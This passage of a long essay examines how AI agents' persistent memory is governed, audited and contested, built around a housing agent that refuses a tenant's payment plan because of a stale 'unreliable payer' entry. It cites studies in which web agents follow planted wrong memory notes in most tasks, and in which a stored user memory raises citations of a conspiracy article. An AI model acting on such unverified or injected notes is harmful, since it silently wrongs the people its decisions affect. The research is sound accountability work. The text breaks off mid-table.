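Actionability affects how strict the other answers need to be. A mistaken description does limited damage if it only changes an agent's tone. If the description could cause someone to lose a payment plan, it needs a clear source and a way to undo it.

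Ding and colleagues also name five invariants, conditions that should hold however often an agent changes its memory:

- Authority monotonicity: an item may influence an action only under a permission that is still in force.
- Scope non-expansion: a change may narrow an item's scope or preserve it, but may not silently widen it.
- Deletion propagation: deleting an item also removes it from whatever the agent derived from it.
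- Provenance preservation: a summary keeps enough of its origins for someone to verify and revise it.
- Rollback traceability: every action has a link to the items that justified it, so that the discovery of a bad item leads to a limited set of decisions to repair.

The housing agent fails at least three of these tests. The June entry widened the scope, the 90-day deletion did not cover that entry, and the entry did not record its origins. The agent also fails the test of rollback traceability unless the provider logs what the agent retrieves. An auditor could not establish any of this from the memory's current contents alone, because each test compares an entry with a source, a permission, a deletion or a decision.

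Researchers have paid less attention to such controls than to accumulating memory. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 160 addressed mutability, 153 provenance, 88 auditing, 72 authority and 66 forgetting. None reported how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Most of the survey's later searches targeted governance research, so the survey didn't simply overlook it. Those searches more than quadrupled the collection, but the share of works on governance rose only from about a sixth to a third.

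Rollback may be rare because most agent memory is disposable and a developer can overwrite a stale preference. Ding and colleagues accept this explanation for temporary memory. It doesn't excuse a provider whose agent keeps a judgment for months and then refuses someone because of it.

The Always-On Evaluation Protocol is a draft test for memory software. It runs a system through a sequence of events, takes a snapshot of its memory, and scores whether required changes and repairs took place and how good the system's answers are. The pilot found that current memory wrappers, the packages that add memory to a model, don't expose some of the governance fields. If a package doesn't report who authorised an item, for example, an outsider can't tell whether a withdrawn permission has taken effect.

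### Keeping versions, and keeping summaries apart

Programmers have long used version control to see how code changed and to restore earlier states. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, apply the idea to an agent's memory. Each time the agent writes, the system adds an event to a permanent log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory:

$$S(v_j) = \operatorname{snap}(\langle e_1, \dots, e_{t_j} \rangle)$$

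The snapshot $S$ for version $v_j$ holds the state of the memory after the first $t_j$ events. A pointer marks one version as active, and the agent can read only that version, so moving the pointer back undoes every later change at once. The system stores a short description of each change and matches a request such as "go back to before I moved house" against those descriptions, so users don't need to know version numbers.

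Google's commercial memory service keeps a separate history for each entry instead. Both approaches have drawbacks for the tenant. If the provider restores its agent's whole memory as it stood in May, "unreliable payer" disappears, but so does everything the agent has learned since, including the repair request from September. Restoring a single entry keeps the repair request, but also keeps anything the agent concluded from "unreliable payer". Neither reverses the refusal, and Su and colleagues don't try to undo effects outside the memory.

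*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes how Kumiho, the system that keeps every revision, also stores a link from each conclusion to the entries it depends on. After a change, a function called AnalyzeImpact follows these links and lists the conclusions that may need another look. If the provider corrected "pays late", the list would include "unreliable payer". Park, whose company sells Kumiho, says that changing one file in Letta's file-based memory does not identify the others that rely on it. AnalyzeImpact can't find a dependency that the agent failed to record when it wrote the entry.

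A system can also keep summaries entirely separate from the evidence. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, keep a log of events in one store and facts in another. A fixed program computes the facts from the log. In their example, a robot fails to grip glass cups three times with a force of 15 newtons and succeeds twelve times with 25. The program then stores a recommendation of 25 newtons, with a confidence of 0.83, a count of 15 observations and a pointer to supporting events. The agent can read this fact but not edit it. Running the program again on the same log gives the same result, so an auditor can check any fact by recomputing it.

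A housing agent that worked this way might store "one late payment in six" with a link to the rent account, so the tenant could check the count. If the account contained a mistake, the provider could correct it and run the program again, which would remove the mistake from the summary. Each run also starts from the original events, which avoids the errors that compound when an agent rewrites old summaries.

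However, Qin and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and it suits things that a program can count, unlike a parent's stay in hospital. They leave summaries by a language model for future work, because the model's output varies between runs and is harder to audit. But most current agents use a language model for their summaries, so linking each summary to its sources is more realistic for them than guaranteeing that it follows from those sources.

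All three designs conflict with forgetting, since a permanent log or an old snapshot keeps what the 90-day rule deletes. As a compromise, the provider can redact the text about the mother's illness and keep a note that the message existed.

### An audit of a companion agent

A published policy and a version history are only useful if the software does what its designers specified. *Where the Evidence Lives* describes a memory system that failed to do so throughout its deployment without anyone noticing. The system was part of Lita, a companion agent that started conversations with its users on Slack. Nine colleagues of the researchers who built Lita used it for about a month.

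The audit uses the agent's description of itself, users' ratings of that description, the log of what the agent wrote to memory, and the source code. The auditor turns the self-description into testable claims and works out what evidence would establish each one. The auditor then compares users' ratings with the logs and the code, and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. Each unresolved result includes a reason, so readers can tell whether the evidence was inconclusive or the claim was never examined.

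Lita had three layers of lasting memory. The designers meant two of them to accumulate, so that seeing the same thing again would strengthen an existing entry. The third only had to retain facts.

| Layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Worked as designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about each user | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| Patterns in each user's behaviour | 402 | 106 | No |
| Lita's account of how it was changing | 184 | 50 | No |

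Every entry in the two failed layers started with a confidence of 0.3, and a repeated observation should have raised it. To detect repeats, the code split each entry at the spaces and looked for at least three shared words. The entries were in Japanese, which has no spaces between words, so the code treated each entry as a single word, never found a match, and left every confidence at 0.3. When a layer filled up, the code was meant to drop the entry with the lowest confidence, but because all the entries were tied, it dropped the oldest.

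Lita discarded 73.6% of its 402 observations about users' behaviour. The bug explains only part of this loss, because this layer could hold only twelve observations per person. Across ten accounts, including a pilot user's, it could keep at most 120 observations as separate entries even if everything worked. The most talkative participant ended with 12 of 61 observations, the maximum. The bug's main effect was that Lita selected which observations to keep only by age, regardless of how often they were repeated.

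Users saw little sign of this. On average, they rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%. Both ratings were at or above the midpoint, although only the first concerned a layer that worked. The participants were not generally credulous, since only one of the nine agreed that conversations had changed Lita. But the group was small and had little exposure to the agent. The ratings were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people whose observations Lita lost were less satisfied.

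Participants could also enter a command to list what Lita remembered about them. The list would not have revealed the fault, because it showed only the current contents of Lita's memory. An observation that Lita had made five times looked the same as one it had made once, and discarded observations were missing. A user may notice when an agent forgets something specific, but will usually notice nothing when it discards an observation.

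Anyone with the logs could have found the fault quickly. The paper recommends that operators routinely report how many entries an agent wrote, merged and kept, and how its confidence levels are distributed. These figures would take little effort to publish and need not reveal anything about an individual. Suppose the housing provider's policy is that punctual payments should offset an earlier late one. If its agent has read thousands of payment records and never revised an entry because of them, that part of the policy isn't working.

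Counts can't show whether a merge was right. The researchers replayed Lita's writes to estimate what a working consolidation step would have combined. A language model judged about a quarter of the entries in Lita's account of itself redundant. Two people applying the same criterion to a sample of 100 pairs agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A log can prove that a consolidation step ran, but the tenant and the provider could read the same log and still disagree about whether two late payments amount to a pattern.

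### What developers did with memory they could edit

Lita's users had no access to the logs or the code. Developers who work with coding agents have more access and more skill, so if they rarely check an agent's memory, tenants are unlikely to check it more often.

All 12 developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to see and edit the memory the agent was actually using, and to confirm entries before the agent stored them. They also wanted the agent to point out outdated or conflicting entries. In practice, 11 rarely inspected individual entries, and 10 checked memory only when a result was wrong. Seven asked the agent to repeat what it remembered, which relies on the agent's own report.

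MemoSync is a response to this gap between what developers want and what they do. Before each task, it proposes new memory entries with a scope (personal, project or session), flags conflicts, and lists the entries it plans to use. The developer can change all of this before the agent starts. Afterwards, a separate model call reports whether the agent followed each entry, but it is harder to establish that an entry influenced an action.

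In the main evaluation, 132 people with experience of AI coding tools each built parts of two rental websites in four sessions. One group had automatic memory with a readable summary, another shared an editable text file with the agent, and the third used MemoSync.

| Type of memory | Stored text matched what users wanted | Users judged stored text accurately | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 77.6% | 87.1% | 47.7% |
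| Shared text file | 66.2% | 76.2% | 51.1% |
| MemoSync | 88.0% | 93.6% | 59.8% |

People with the text file could read and edit everything, but they scored lowest on both memory measures. Zhang and colleagues think these participants lost track as the file grew. On average, MemoSync's users looked at memory about 70 times and made about 25 changes, while people in the other groups looked fewer than 10 times and made fewer than one change. MemoSync's users didn't report a heavier workload.

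The accuracy questionnaire showed participants entries that the agent had stored in full and asked how completely they thought the agent remembered each one. The correct answer was always the top rating, so a person who simply trusted the agent would have scored as well as one who had checked. An attention test caught people who answered without reading, but it could not identify those who trusted the agent without checking. The measure of whether stored text matched what users wanted may also favour MemoSync, since people who have just approved an entry are likely to say they wanted it.

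The task scores are better evidence because they came from the finished code. But MemoSync's users were already ahead in the first session, when there was little memory to manage. Some of the benefit may have come from reviewing requirements before each task, and the study can't separate the effects of MemoSync's features.

In another trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. They generally welcomed it but wanted fewer requests for confirmation. One gave the agent a task, left to write a paper, and returned to find a report that the agent had broken a stored rule.

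MemoSync made checking manageable by selecting what to show people, but Zhang and colleagues warn that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss whatever the aid doesn't flag. They want the interface to show which entries the agent left out, and why. They also want it to distinguish the agent's choices from the developer's, so that developers don't take the blame for decisions they barely controlled.

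### Should the law require editable memory?

Most of the controls described above exist because a company decided to offer them, and the company can change or withdraw them even if people depend on them. OpenAI's vary by plan, region, platform and workspace. When Anthropic moved Claude's users to its new memory, it gave them until September 9, 2026 to export the old one (*Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the organisation's owners decide whether memory is available.

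The best reason to make editable memory a legal requirement is that a tenant did not choose the housing provider's agent and can't replace it, whereas dissatisfied ChatGPT users can move to another product. The requirement also looks feasible, at least for large companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic already let users correct what their products remember.

One objection is that people could delete accurate entries, such as a tenant's record of owing six months' rent, when a provider needs reliable records. The law could address this by giving people a right to correct errors and attach a statement, while the provider keeps a disputed entry and marks it as disputed. The history would include every edit, including the provider's.

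A more serious objection is that few people would use the right. If developers seldom read the memory of tools they use every day, most tenants will look at the memory kept about them only after a refusal, and some will never learn that it exists. An edit button would also not have fixed Lita's fault. If operators had to keep a history of changes, disclose their summarising instructions and publish the totals that the Lita audit recommends, a tenants' association or a regulator could do the checking for people who never open their own file.

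European data-protection law already gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, so a new rule would add most by imposing these duties on operators. The right to correct a record would also have to belong to the person it describes, whether or not that person has an account. Otherwise the tenant's mother could not correct a record of her own illness.

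## Tracing a decision back to a memory

If the provider hands over a complete history of the "unreliable payer" entry, including the March message, the June rewrite and the deletion, the tenant can show that the entry is unfair. But the provider can still reply that the entry had nothing to do with the refusal in September. The history doesn't show whether that is true, because it covers only how the entry came to exist. An entry affects a decision only if the agent retrieves it, the scaffold puts it in the context window, and the model acts on it.

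### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that testing whether an agent can recall stored memories does not show what enters its operative context and guides its behaviour. The operative context can be smaller than even the context window, since a model may ignore text it has been given.

In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory program sent reminders to an agent working through long tasks. The reminders helped when they brought back information that the agent had already seen but was no longer using. Choosing what to repeat and when worked better on average than showing the agent the whole memory at every step.

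The ICML paper uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases where outdated, uncertain, wrongly scoped or otherwise inappropriate information guides an action and the user can't see it. The September refusal fits this description because the entry was months old and covered far more than one late payment, and the tenant saw only the answer.

Such mistakes are hard to correct because they happen silently. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague. The assistant wrongly records that the user is strictly vegetarian. Three weeks later the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday, and the assistant filters out the beef and warns about the user's diet. The warning is annoying, but it reveals the false memory. If the assistant had quietly left steakhouses off a list of suggestions, the user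 might never have noticed.

Entries of this kind are common in at least some agents. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited what two agents had stored after a series of conversations. When the agents stored a proposal the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86–100% of the time. One agent, OpenJarvis, kept the limits in only 4–11% of the stored proposals that originally had them. The other, Hermes, still held the old value after 27–47% of revisions. These figures cover only what the agents stored, not how often such entries later guided an action.

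*Operative Contexts* proposes stress tests for conflict, scope, task demands, and uncertainty. A tester could give the housing agent the note "unreliable payer" together with payment records that contradict it, or check whether a note about March affects a decision in September. The tester could also request a repair, where payment history shouldn't matter, or store "may pay late" and check whether the agent later treats late payment as certain.

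The paper also argues that users should be able to inspect the context that guides an action. Even professionals often cannot do this. The developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed for MemoSync could not see which memories their coding agents used in a given turn, and could influence the choice only by restating things in the prompt.

### Commitments that are never active together

An agent can hold every commitment that a decision requires and still act on only some of them. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, make this point about whether an agent keeps a stable identity, but it applies to any set of rules and facts. They call a commitment active when it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output, so a commitment that is stored but not retrieved is not active.

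Suppose a fair decision about the payment plan needs both the provider's rule that a person must review every refusal ($p$) and the tenant's payment record ($q$). The scaffold loads the rule while the agent plans its work, then replaces it with the payment record before the agent decides. Each was active at some step, but they were never active together. If $\Diamond$ means "at some step during the task", then

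$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q$$

but the reverse does not hold, as the example shows.

Perrier and Bennett turn this into two scores. Weak persistence is the share of occasions when every commitment is active at some step, and strong persistence is the share when all of them are active at the same step. Strong persistence cannot exceed weak persistence. If the rule and the payment record each appeared at some step in all 20 decisions, but at the same step in only 8, the agent would score 1.0 for weak persistence and 0.4 for strong.

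A log of the context window at each step would reveal the problem. Someone who only asked this agent about the rule, and then about the payment record, could miss it, because the agent would answer both questions correctly. Even a perfect strong score wouldn't prove that the agent followed the rule, because the score measures only whether the text was in the context window.

### Comparing runs with and without the entry

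The basic test of whether an entry influenced a decision is to rerun the decision with and without it:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{action} \mid \text{with the entry}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{without the entry})$$

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires such a rerun before a failure can be blamed on an agent's past.

In the housing case, the provider would restore the agent's memory as it stood just before the September decision. A later copy won't do, because the agent may have stored the refusal itself. The provider would keep the same request, instructions, tools and model, and change only whether "unreliable payer" is in the memory. Suppose the agent refuses the payment plan in 41 of 50 runs with the entry and in 12 of 50 without it. The effect is

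$$\frac{41}{50} - \frac{12}{50} = 0.82 - 0.24 = 0.58$$

and the 95% interval is

$$0.58 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{50} + \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{50}} \approx 0.58 \pm 0.16$$

so the true effect plausibly lies between 0.42 and 0.74. The entry makes a refusal much more likely. It isn't the only cause, because the agent still refuses about a quarter of the time without it, perhaps because of the provider's instructions or the model's own tendencies.

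The tenant mainly cares about their own refusal. If the entry never makes a refusal less likely, then 0.24 of the 0.82 would have happened anyway, and the remaining 0.58 depended on the entry. The probability that the tenant would have got the payment plan without the entry is therefore $0.58/0.82 \approx 71\%$. This is strong evidence, but it leaves a 29% chance that the tenant would have been refused anyway.

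The repetition is necessary because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A single approval after the provider deleted the entry would prove little, since the agent approves 18% of the time even with the entry in place. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this variation in a related test. It replaces one of an agent's actions, lets the agent continue from there five times, and compares the results with five fresh continuations from the original action, which serve as a placebo.

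Smaller effects take more runs to detect. With ten runs in each condition, the interval in the housing case would widen to ±0.36, which would still exclude zero. To detect an effect of 0.06, the provider would need roughly 450 runs in each condition if the agent refused about 30% of requests.

A result near zero can also mean that the agent never retrieved the entry. *Causal Memory Policy* splits the effect of an entry $m$ on a given request into two factors:

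$$U(m) = P(m \text{ retrieved}) \times U_R(m)$$

Here $U_R(m)$ is the effect of the entry once it is in the context window. Suppose the housing agent writes its own search queries and finds the note in 40 of the 50 runs. The note's effect once retrieved is then $0.58/0.8 \approx 0.73$. If the search never finds the note, the measured effect is zero, however damaging the note would be in the context window.

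In experiments on long conversation histories, changing the memory store left the retrieved text the same 52.2% of the time. A provider that reports that an entry had no effect should therefore also report whether the entry reached the context window. It can measure $U_R(m)$ directly by placing the entry there.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues apply the comparison before an agent stores a memory. Their method generates three future requests for each proposed memory: one where it should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where the person, time or scope has changed. It answers each request with and without the memory, and a model judges whether the memory improved the answer. In June, the provider could have tested "unreliable payer" on a request for a payment plan, a request for a repair and a request from someone else in the household.

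The method is still weak. Its decision on whether to store a memory matched the user's in 75% of 1,079 cases, but users wanted the memory stored in 72% of them, so an agent that stored everything would have done almost as well. When the cases users wanted stored and those they didn't are weighted equally, the method's accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### When the comparison misleads

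Two entries with the same meaning can hide each other's effect. Suppose the tenant's file contains both "unreliable payer" and "often late with rent", and either is enough to produce 41 refusals in 50 runs. Removing both cuts the refusals to 12, but removing just one leaves them at 41. The provider could therefore truthfully report that neither entry, tested on its own, made a difference.

One solution is to test entries in groups and divide the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what an entry adds across every possible order of adding the entries. Whichever of the two notes comes first adds 0.58 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.29. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this method for the steps of an agent's run. In an artificial example with two interacting steps and one irrelevant step, the method gave the interacting steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant one almost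 nothing. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added entry, reaching 1,024 for ten entries, so in practice the software has to sample them.

Entries that work only in combination cause the opposite error. On one benchmark, *Causal Memory Policy* found that an agent answered correctly about 20% of the time when it lacked at least one memory the question required, and 73% of the time when it had them all. Removing any one of those memories would remove most of the benefit, so testing them one at a time would credit each with nearly all of it.

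The comparison also fails if a summary still repeats what the deleted entry said. The provider might delete "unreliable payer" but overlook a monthly overview that says the tenant has "a history of payment problems". If the agent then refuses in 38 of the 50 runs that are supposedly without the entry, the measured effect falls from 0.58 to 0.06. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that people talk to, warns that summarising can obscure where a statement came from, which can make such a summary hard to find. A safer comparison would use a memory rebuilt from the original messages as if the agent had never written the entry, like the control in Saleh and colleagues' deletion tests.

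A test run on a different model may not explain the original decision. Suppose the provider switches models in November before running the test, and the new model refuses in 6 of 50 runs with the entry and 5 of 50 without it. That would suggest the entry is harmless now, but it may have strongly influenced the September model. The reverse could also happen, with a note that had no effect on the old model strongly influencing the new one. If the old model is no longer available, the test can help the provider decide what to do next, but it can't establish what caused the original refusal.

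### One sentence of memory, six models

Few companies let outsiders control an agent's memory closely enough to run such comparisons. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE (Transparent Research on Agent Contexts and Environments), a framework that gives researchers this control through an open-source scaffold. They can change the memory, instructions or tools while keeping everything else the same, and TRACE records the full input to every model call. It runs the conditions in random order so that an unannounced model update is less likely to affect one condition more than another. It also records both the model the researcher requested and the one the provider reports using, since a model's name may not always refer to the same version.

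Hagar used TRACE to test whether an agent's memory of its user affects the sources it cites about the 2026 US midterm elections. Each of five questions, such as which party would win the Senate, came with a fixed set of ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times with no memory and ten times with each of nine short memories, for 3,000 answers in total. Every answer with a memory had a matching answer without one, from the same model with the articles in the same order.

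Memories such as "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name had the strongest effects, making that publisher appear among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. With a right-leaning publisher, the rate for GPT-6 Luna rose from 8% to 58%. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the memory's content mattered, not just the presence of an extra sentence.

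Identifying the user as a Republican shifted the first three sources to the right. The shift was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. Identifying the user as a Democrat produced a smaller shift to the left that could have been due to chance. The models already leaned left without any memory, so they may have had less room to shift further in that direction.

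Another memory described the user as distrustful of the mainstream media and as developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It made the models cite the false or conspiratorial article 6.3 points more often on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such an article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never did. Because the memory combined distrust with interest in a particular theory, the experiment can't separate their effects. A citation also isn't necessarily an endorsement, since an answer may cite an article to rebut it.

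Users may want some of these effects. Someone who likes a publisher may be glad to see it cited more often. The harder cases are effects that users would object to if they knew about them.

Hagar placed the memory in the context window every time, so the results measure a memory's effect after retrieval. In a real product, a one-sentence memory would compete with many others for retrieval, so its average effect could be smaller. Hagar also warns that the results may not carry over to commercial scaffolds.

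### How often agents follow a wrong note

An agent following bad instructions from its own memory is a more serious problem than a shift in sources. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied agents that operate websites. For each task, they compared a run without memory to runs in which the agent saw a short note containing either useful advice or plausible advice that was wrong for the task. The runs started from the same state, and the models always chose their most likely output, so differences came from the note.

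In the main comparison, five models attempted up to 77 tasks with the wrong note visible at every step. They followed its advice at the first step in 63–72% of tasks. On those tasks, they succeeded 17–31% of the time, compared with 23–49% on the same tasks without the note.

More capable models followed the wrong notes about as often as weaker ones, but their scores had further to fall. On tasks where the models followed the notes, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while Gemma-4-E4B's fell from 23.4% to 21.3%. The drop was statistically clear for just two of the five models. Chen, Bai and Yuille also chose the 77 tasks because notes affected their outcomes, which may exaggerate the effect.

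They therefore built a second benchmark of 231 tasks that were not selected by outcome. Wrong notes lowered the overall success rate by 9.5 to 26.0 percentage points across four models, while notes about unrelated tasks changed it by less than 3 points. Moving the note from the system prompt, where a developer's instructions go, to the bottom of each web page's description made almost no difference.

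In the first set of tasks, after a wrong note changed an agent's course, the agent returned to the path it would have taken without the note only 7–15% of the time. When a helpful note changed its course, it returned 27–42% of the time. For one model, a warning to verify before acting reduced the damage from wrong notes by 17.2 points but also cut the benefit of good notes by 11.0 points, so the warning seems to have made the model more doubtful of notes in general.

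The wrong notes were direct instructions, whereas "unreliable payer" is a description, so these results don't show how often a housing agent would act on that label. They do suggest that a provider can't rely on an agent to notice a bad note and recover by itself.

### Working from the log

When nobody can rerun a decision, an investigator has to rely on the log. *Delivered, Not Used* analyses logs more carefully than most studies. It covers 8,000 runs of a coding agent, which attempted 500 software tasks four times with each of four memory set-ups. A language model read the log of each run and compared every memory entry the agent received with what the agent could already see. It then checked whether any of the agent's later actions depended on that entry.

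Most entries had no visible influence. On average, 71.5–98.6% of the entries in a delivery were irrelevant to the task, depending on the set-up. The agent also left 51–80% of the relevant ones unused. In two of the three memory systems, most deliveries repeated text that was still in the context window. An action that agrees with a memory may therefore have come from information the agent already had or from an existing plan.

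The agent acted on 714 entries. The judge found that 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference, and it could not determine the effect of the other 213. For about half of the entries, the first action the judge traced to the entry came after the step at which the agent first saw it, so someone who examined only the agent's immediate response would miss these uses.

An entry's accuracy was a poor predictor of harm. Of the 16 harmful entries, the evidence contradicted only 3, and 5 others gave advice irrelevant to the task. The agent benefited from following another 10 entries even though the evidence contradicted their claims, for example because testing a wrong suggestion revealed the real fault. So neither a tenant who proves an entry false nor a provider that proves it true has shown whether it caused a refusal.

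Outcomes also varied a lot by chance. In 87 runs, the agent used memory and failed a task that it had solved in all four attempts without memory. In 80 of those runs, the judge found no memory entry that the agent had acted on. Comparing one run with memory to one without would have wrongly attributed many of these failures to the memory.

This method needs no reruns, so an investigator could apply it to a decision that nobody can now reproduce. But it identifies only apparent uses of memory and can't establish what would have happened without them. It also depends on a language model's judgment. The study covered only software tasks, where a test or an error message often shows whether an action helped, whereas a refused payment plan provides no such check.

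Differences in the entries probably explain why the study found low rates of use while Chen, Bai and Yuille found high compliance. Most of the coding agent's memories had little to do with its task, while the web agents received a short, specific note about theirs. "Unreliable payer" is more like the web agents' notes in that it is short and directly relevant to a payment plan.

Quicker ways of reading a log can be very inaccurate. According to *Causal Agent Replay*, the best language-model judges identify the step responsible for a failure only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. An agent often commits to a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attribution tool wrongly identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases where the cause was in memory. A housing provider that trusted such a finding might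 replace the model but leave "unreliable payer" in the file, where the next model would read it.

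## How a challenge works, from complaint to remedy

If a rerun shows that "unreliable payer" made the September refusal much more likely, the tenant has good evidence, but nobody has to act on it. To get the refusal overturned, the tenant needs a right to complain, and someone at the provider needs a duty to answer and the power to reverse it.

### Why people should have a say in the procedure

One reason to allow challenges is that complaints expose errors. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) discusses this reason for courts that use AI. It describes a utilitarian view that a safeguard is worth having if it saves more than it costs. The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure.

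Here is how that might look for the housing provider, with invented numbers. A review costs €40 and corrects half of the wrong refusals it examines, and each wrong refusal costs a tenant €500. If a share $p$ of the refusals under review are wrong, reviewing pays for itself when

$$0.5 \times p \times 500 > 40$$

which means when more than 16% are wrong. A provider that believed its error rate was 5% could decide on these grounds not to review small cases at all.

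But a summarising rule can mislabel hundreds of tenants in the same way. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that AI tools used at scale spread their errors further than one mistaken judge could. If a €4,000 review of the rule prevents 30 wrong refusals, it saves €15,000. Even someone who cares only about costs should therefore want complaints to cover the memory policy.

Other theories treat a hearing as something the provider owes the tenant. Ronald Dworkin held that people have a right to a correct decision even when society would be better off tolerating a mistake. Dignitarian theories go further and hold that the process matters in itself, so a tenant is wronged if nobody lets them respond to the label, even if the provider would have refused them anyway.

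Legitimacy is a third reason. The provider may tell its agent to keep whatever helps with later decisions and to leave out sensitive information. The March message about the hospital falls under both instructions, so a person or a model has to choose between them. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that alignment normally requires such choices. Razeghi cites research on the preference judgments that developers use to train models, which found that in many cases the stated principles conflicted or did not settle the matter. The final label does not show the choice behind it. Razeghi wants a record, open to outside review, of why one principle overrode another, similar to the reasons a judge gives for a ruling. People who disagree about how long a landlord may keep a family's medical news might still accept a decision that comes with reasons and a right of appeal.

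At a minimum, the provider should apply the same rule to everyone and choose that rule before seeing the case. Kroll and colleagues called this *procedural regularity* in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), and proposed cryptographic methods by which an organisation could prove that it had followed such a rule without publishing it. A housing provider could use such a method to show that it had not rewritten its summarising instruction to disadvantage one tenant. However, a rule that turns every late payment into "unreliable payer" can meet this standard and still give every tenant it labels the same grounds for complaint.

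### The objection to relying on agreement

The same problem affects the "fair process" view of alignment, which relies on agreement about how to decide. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* distinguishes three sources of misalignment: a system may pursue a poor proxy for the real goal, people may lack information about what it does, or the people it serves may want different things. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. An agreed procedure deals with differences in what people want, so it can leave the poor proxy and the lack of information in place.

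The paper's main example is predictive policing. The stated goal is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which largely measure where police have patrolled. It sends more patrols to those areas, which leads to more arrests there. The new arrests then seem to confirm the prediction. This could happen even if a town adopted the system through a flawless vote.

A housing agent could produce a similar loop. Suppose tenants and provider agree that the agent should watch for people likely to fall into arrears. The agent refuses payment plans to tenants it has labelled unreliable. Some of them then fall into arrears because they have no plan, and the arrears seem to confirm the label. Tenants can't see the agent's notes, so they can't tell that the refusals caused part of the problem.

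The agreement may also be worth little. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how technology companies choose who takes part in their consultations and which questions are open to discussion. People whose interests nobody thought of are left out, and a consensus among the participants can hide this omission.

These objections are strong against the idea that agreeing on a procedure once makes an agent aligned, but weaker against a procedure that people can keep using, including to contest the proxy itself. *Relative Principals* comes close to this position. It concludes that institutions have to manage misalignment over time and that part of their job is to determine how affected communities can contest decisions.

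Cohen and Suzor say such contestation requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that information is available from independent sources. In the housing case, this means a tenants' association can bring a complaint, someone who did not write the memory policy judges it, and the evidence includes logs as well as the agent's own account. If the provider withholds its logs and summarising instructions, the objection still holds, and the appeal procedure mainly makes the provider's decisions look better than they are.

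### Standing and notice

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out a model by Lyons and colleagues in which an organisation must specify what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable and what kind of review follows. After a decision, the organisation tells the person about it and their right to contest it, explains the decision, and provides a way to trigger the review.

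The tenant clearly has standing, meaning the right to bring a challenge, because the agent refused their request. The tenant's mother has no decision to appeal, but the agent stored a fact about her health. Standing should therefore depend on being the subject of a record or being affected by its use, not on having an account. Tenants with the same label who have not yet asked for anything also have reason to object to the rule that produced the label.

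Who may bring a challenge can depend on what is being challenged. Anyone the agent might affect, or an association acting for them, could reasonably challenge the summarising policy, because it reveals nothing about a particular person. Far fewer people should be able to see an entry in the agent's memory about a particular tenant.

None of this helps people who don't know an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public sources about AI agents, most of them research papers, to see which safeguards a reader could identify.

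| Safeguard | Sources that showed it clearly |
|---|---|
| A record of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one source gave a clear way to challenge an action, and it was a general framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues that did not describe an agent. One person did most of the coding and the sources were hand-picked, so the exact numbers mean little. Companies may also have safeguards that they don't publish. But the gap is large, and it matters for outsiders because, as Shi and DiFranzo point out, an affected person can't even find the process they would need to use without notice and some identifier for the action.

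The letter refusing the payment plan should therefore say that an agent took part in the decision, list the memory entries available to it at the time, give a reference number, and explain how to object. This list is more useful than a reason a model composes afterwards. Metikoš and Van Domselaar warn that an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the system worked, in which case people may use their appeal to dispute something that barely affected the decision. The list doesn't prove which entry had an effect, but the tenant can use it to decide what to ask about.

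The mother is harder to notify. She receives no letter because nobody decided anything about her, and the provider would have to collect her contact details to tell her that it holds information about her. It would be simpler for the agent not to store information about her illness.

### What the tenant can challenge, and on what grounds

The tenant can challenge an entry if the text itself is at fault. They can challenge its use if the agent should not have relied on it for this decision, even if the text is acceptable. They can also challenge the policy behind the entry if it is a faulty rule that will keep producing similar entries.

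A complaint also needs grounds. Six cover most of what can go wrong with a memory:

| Ground | In the housing case | Main remedy |
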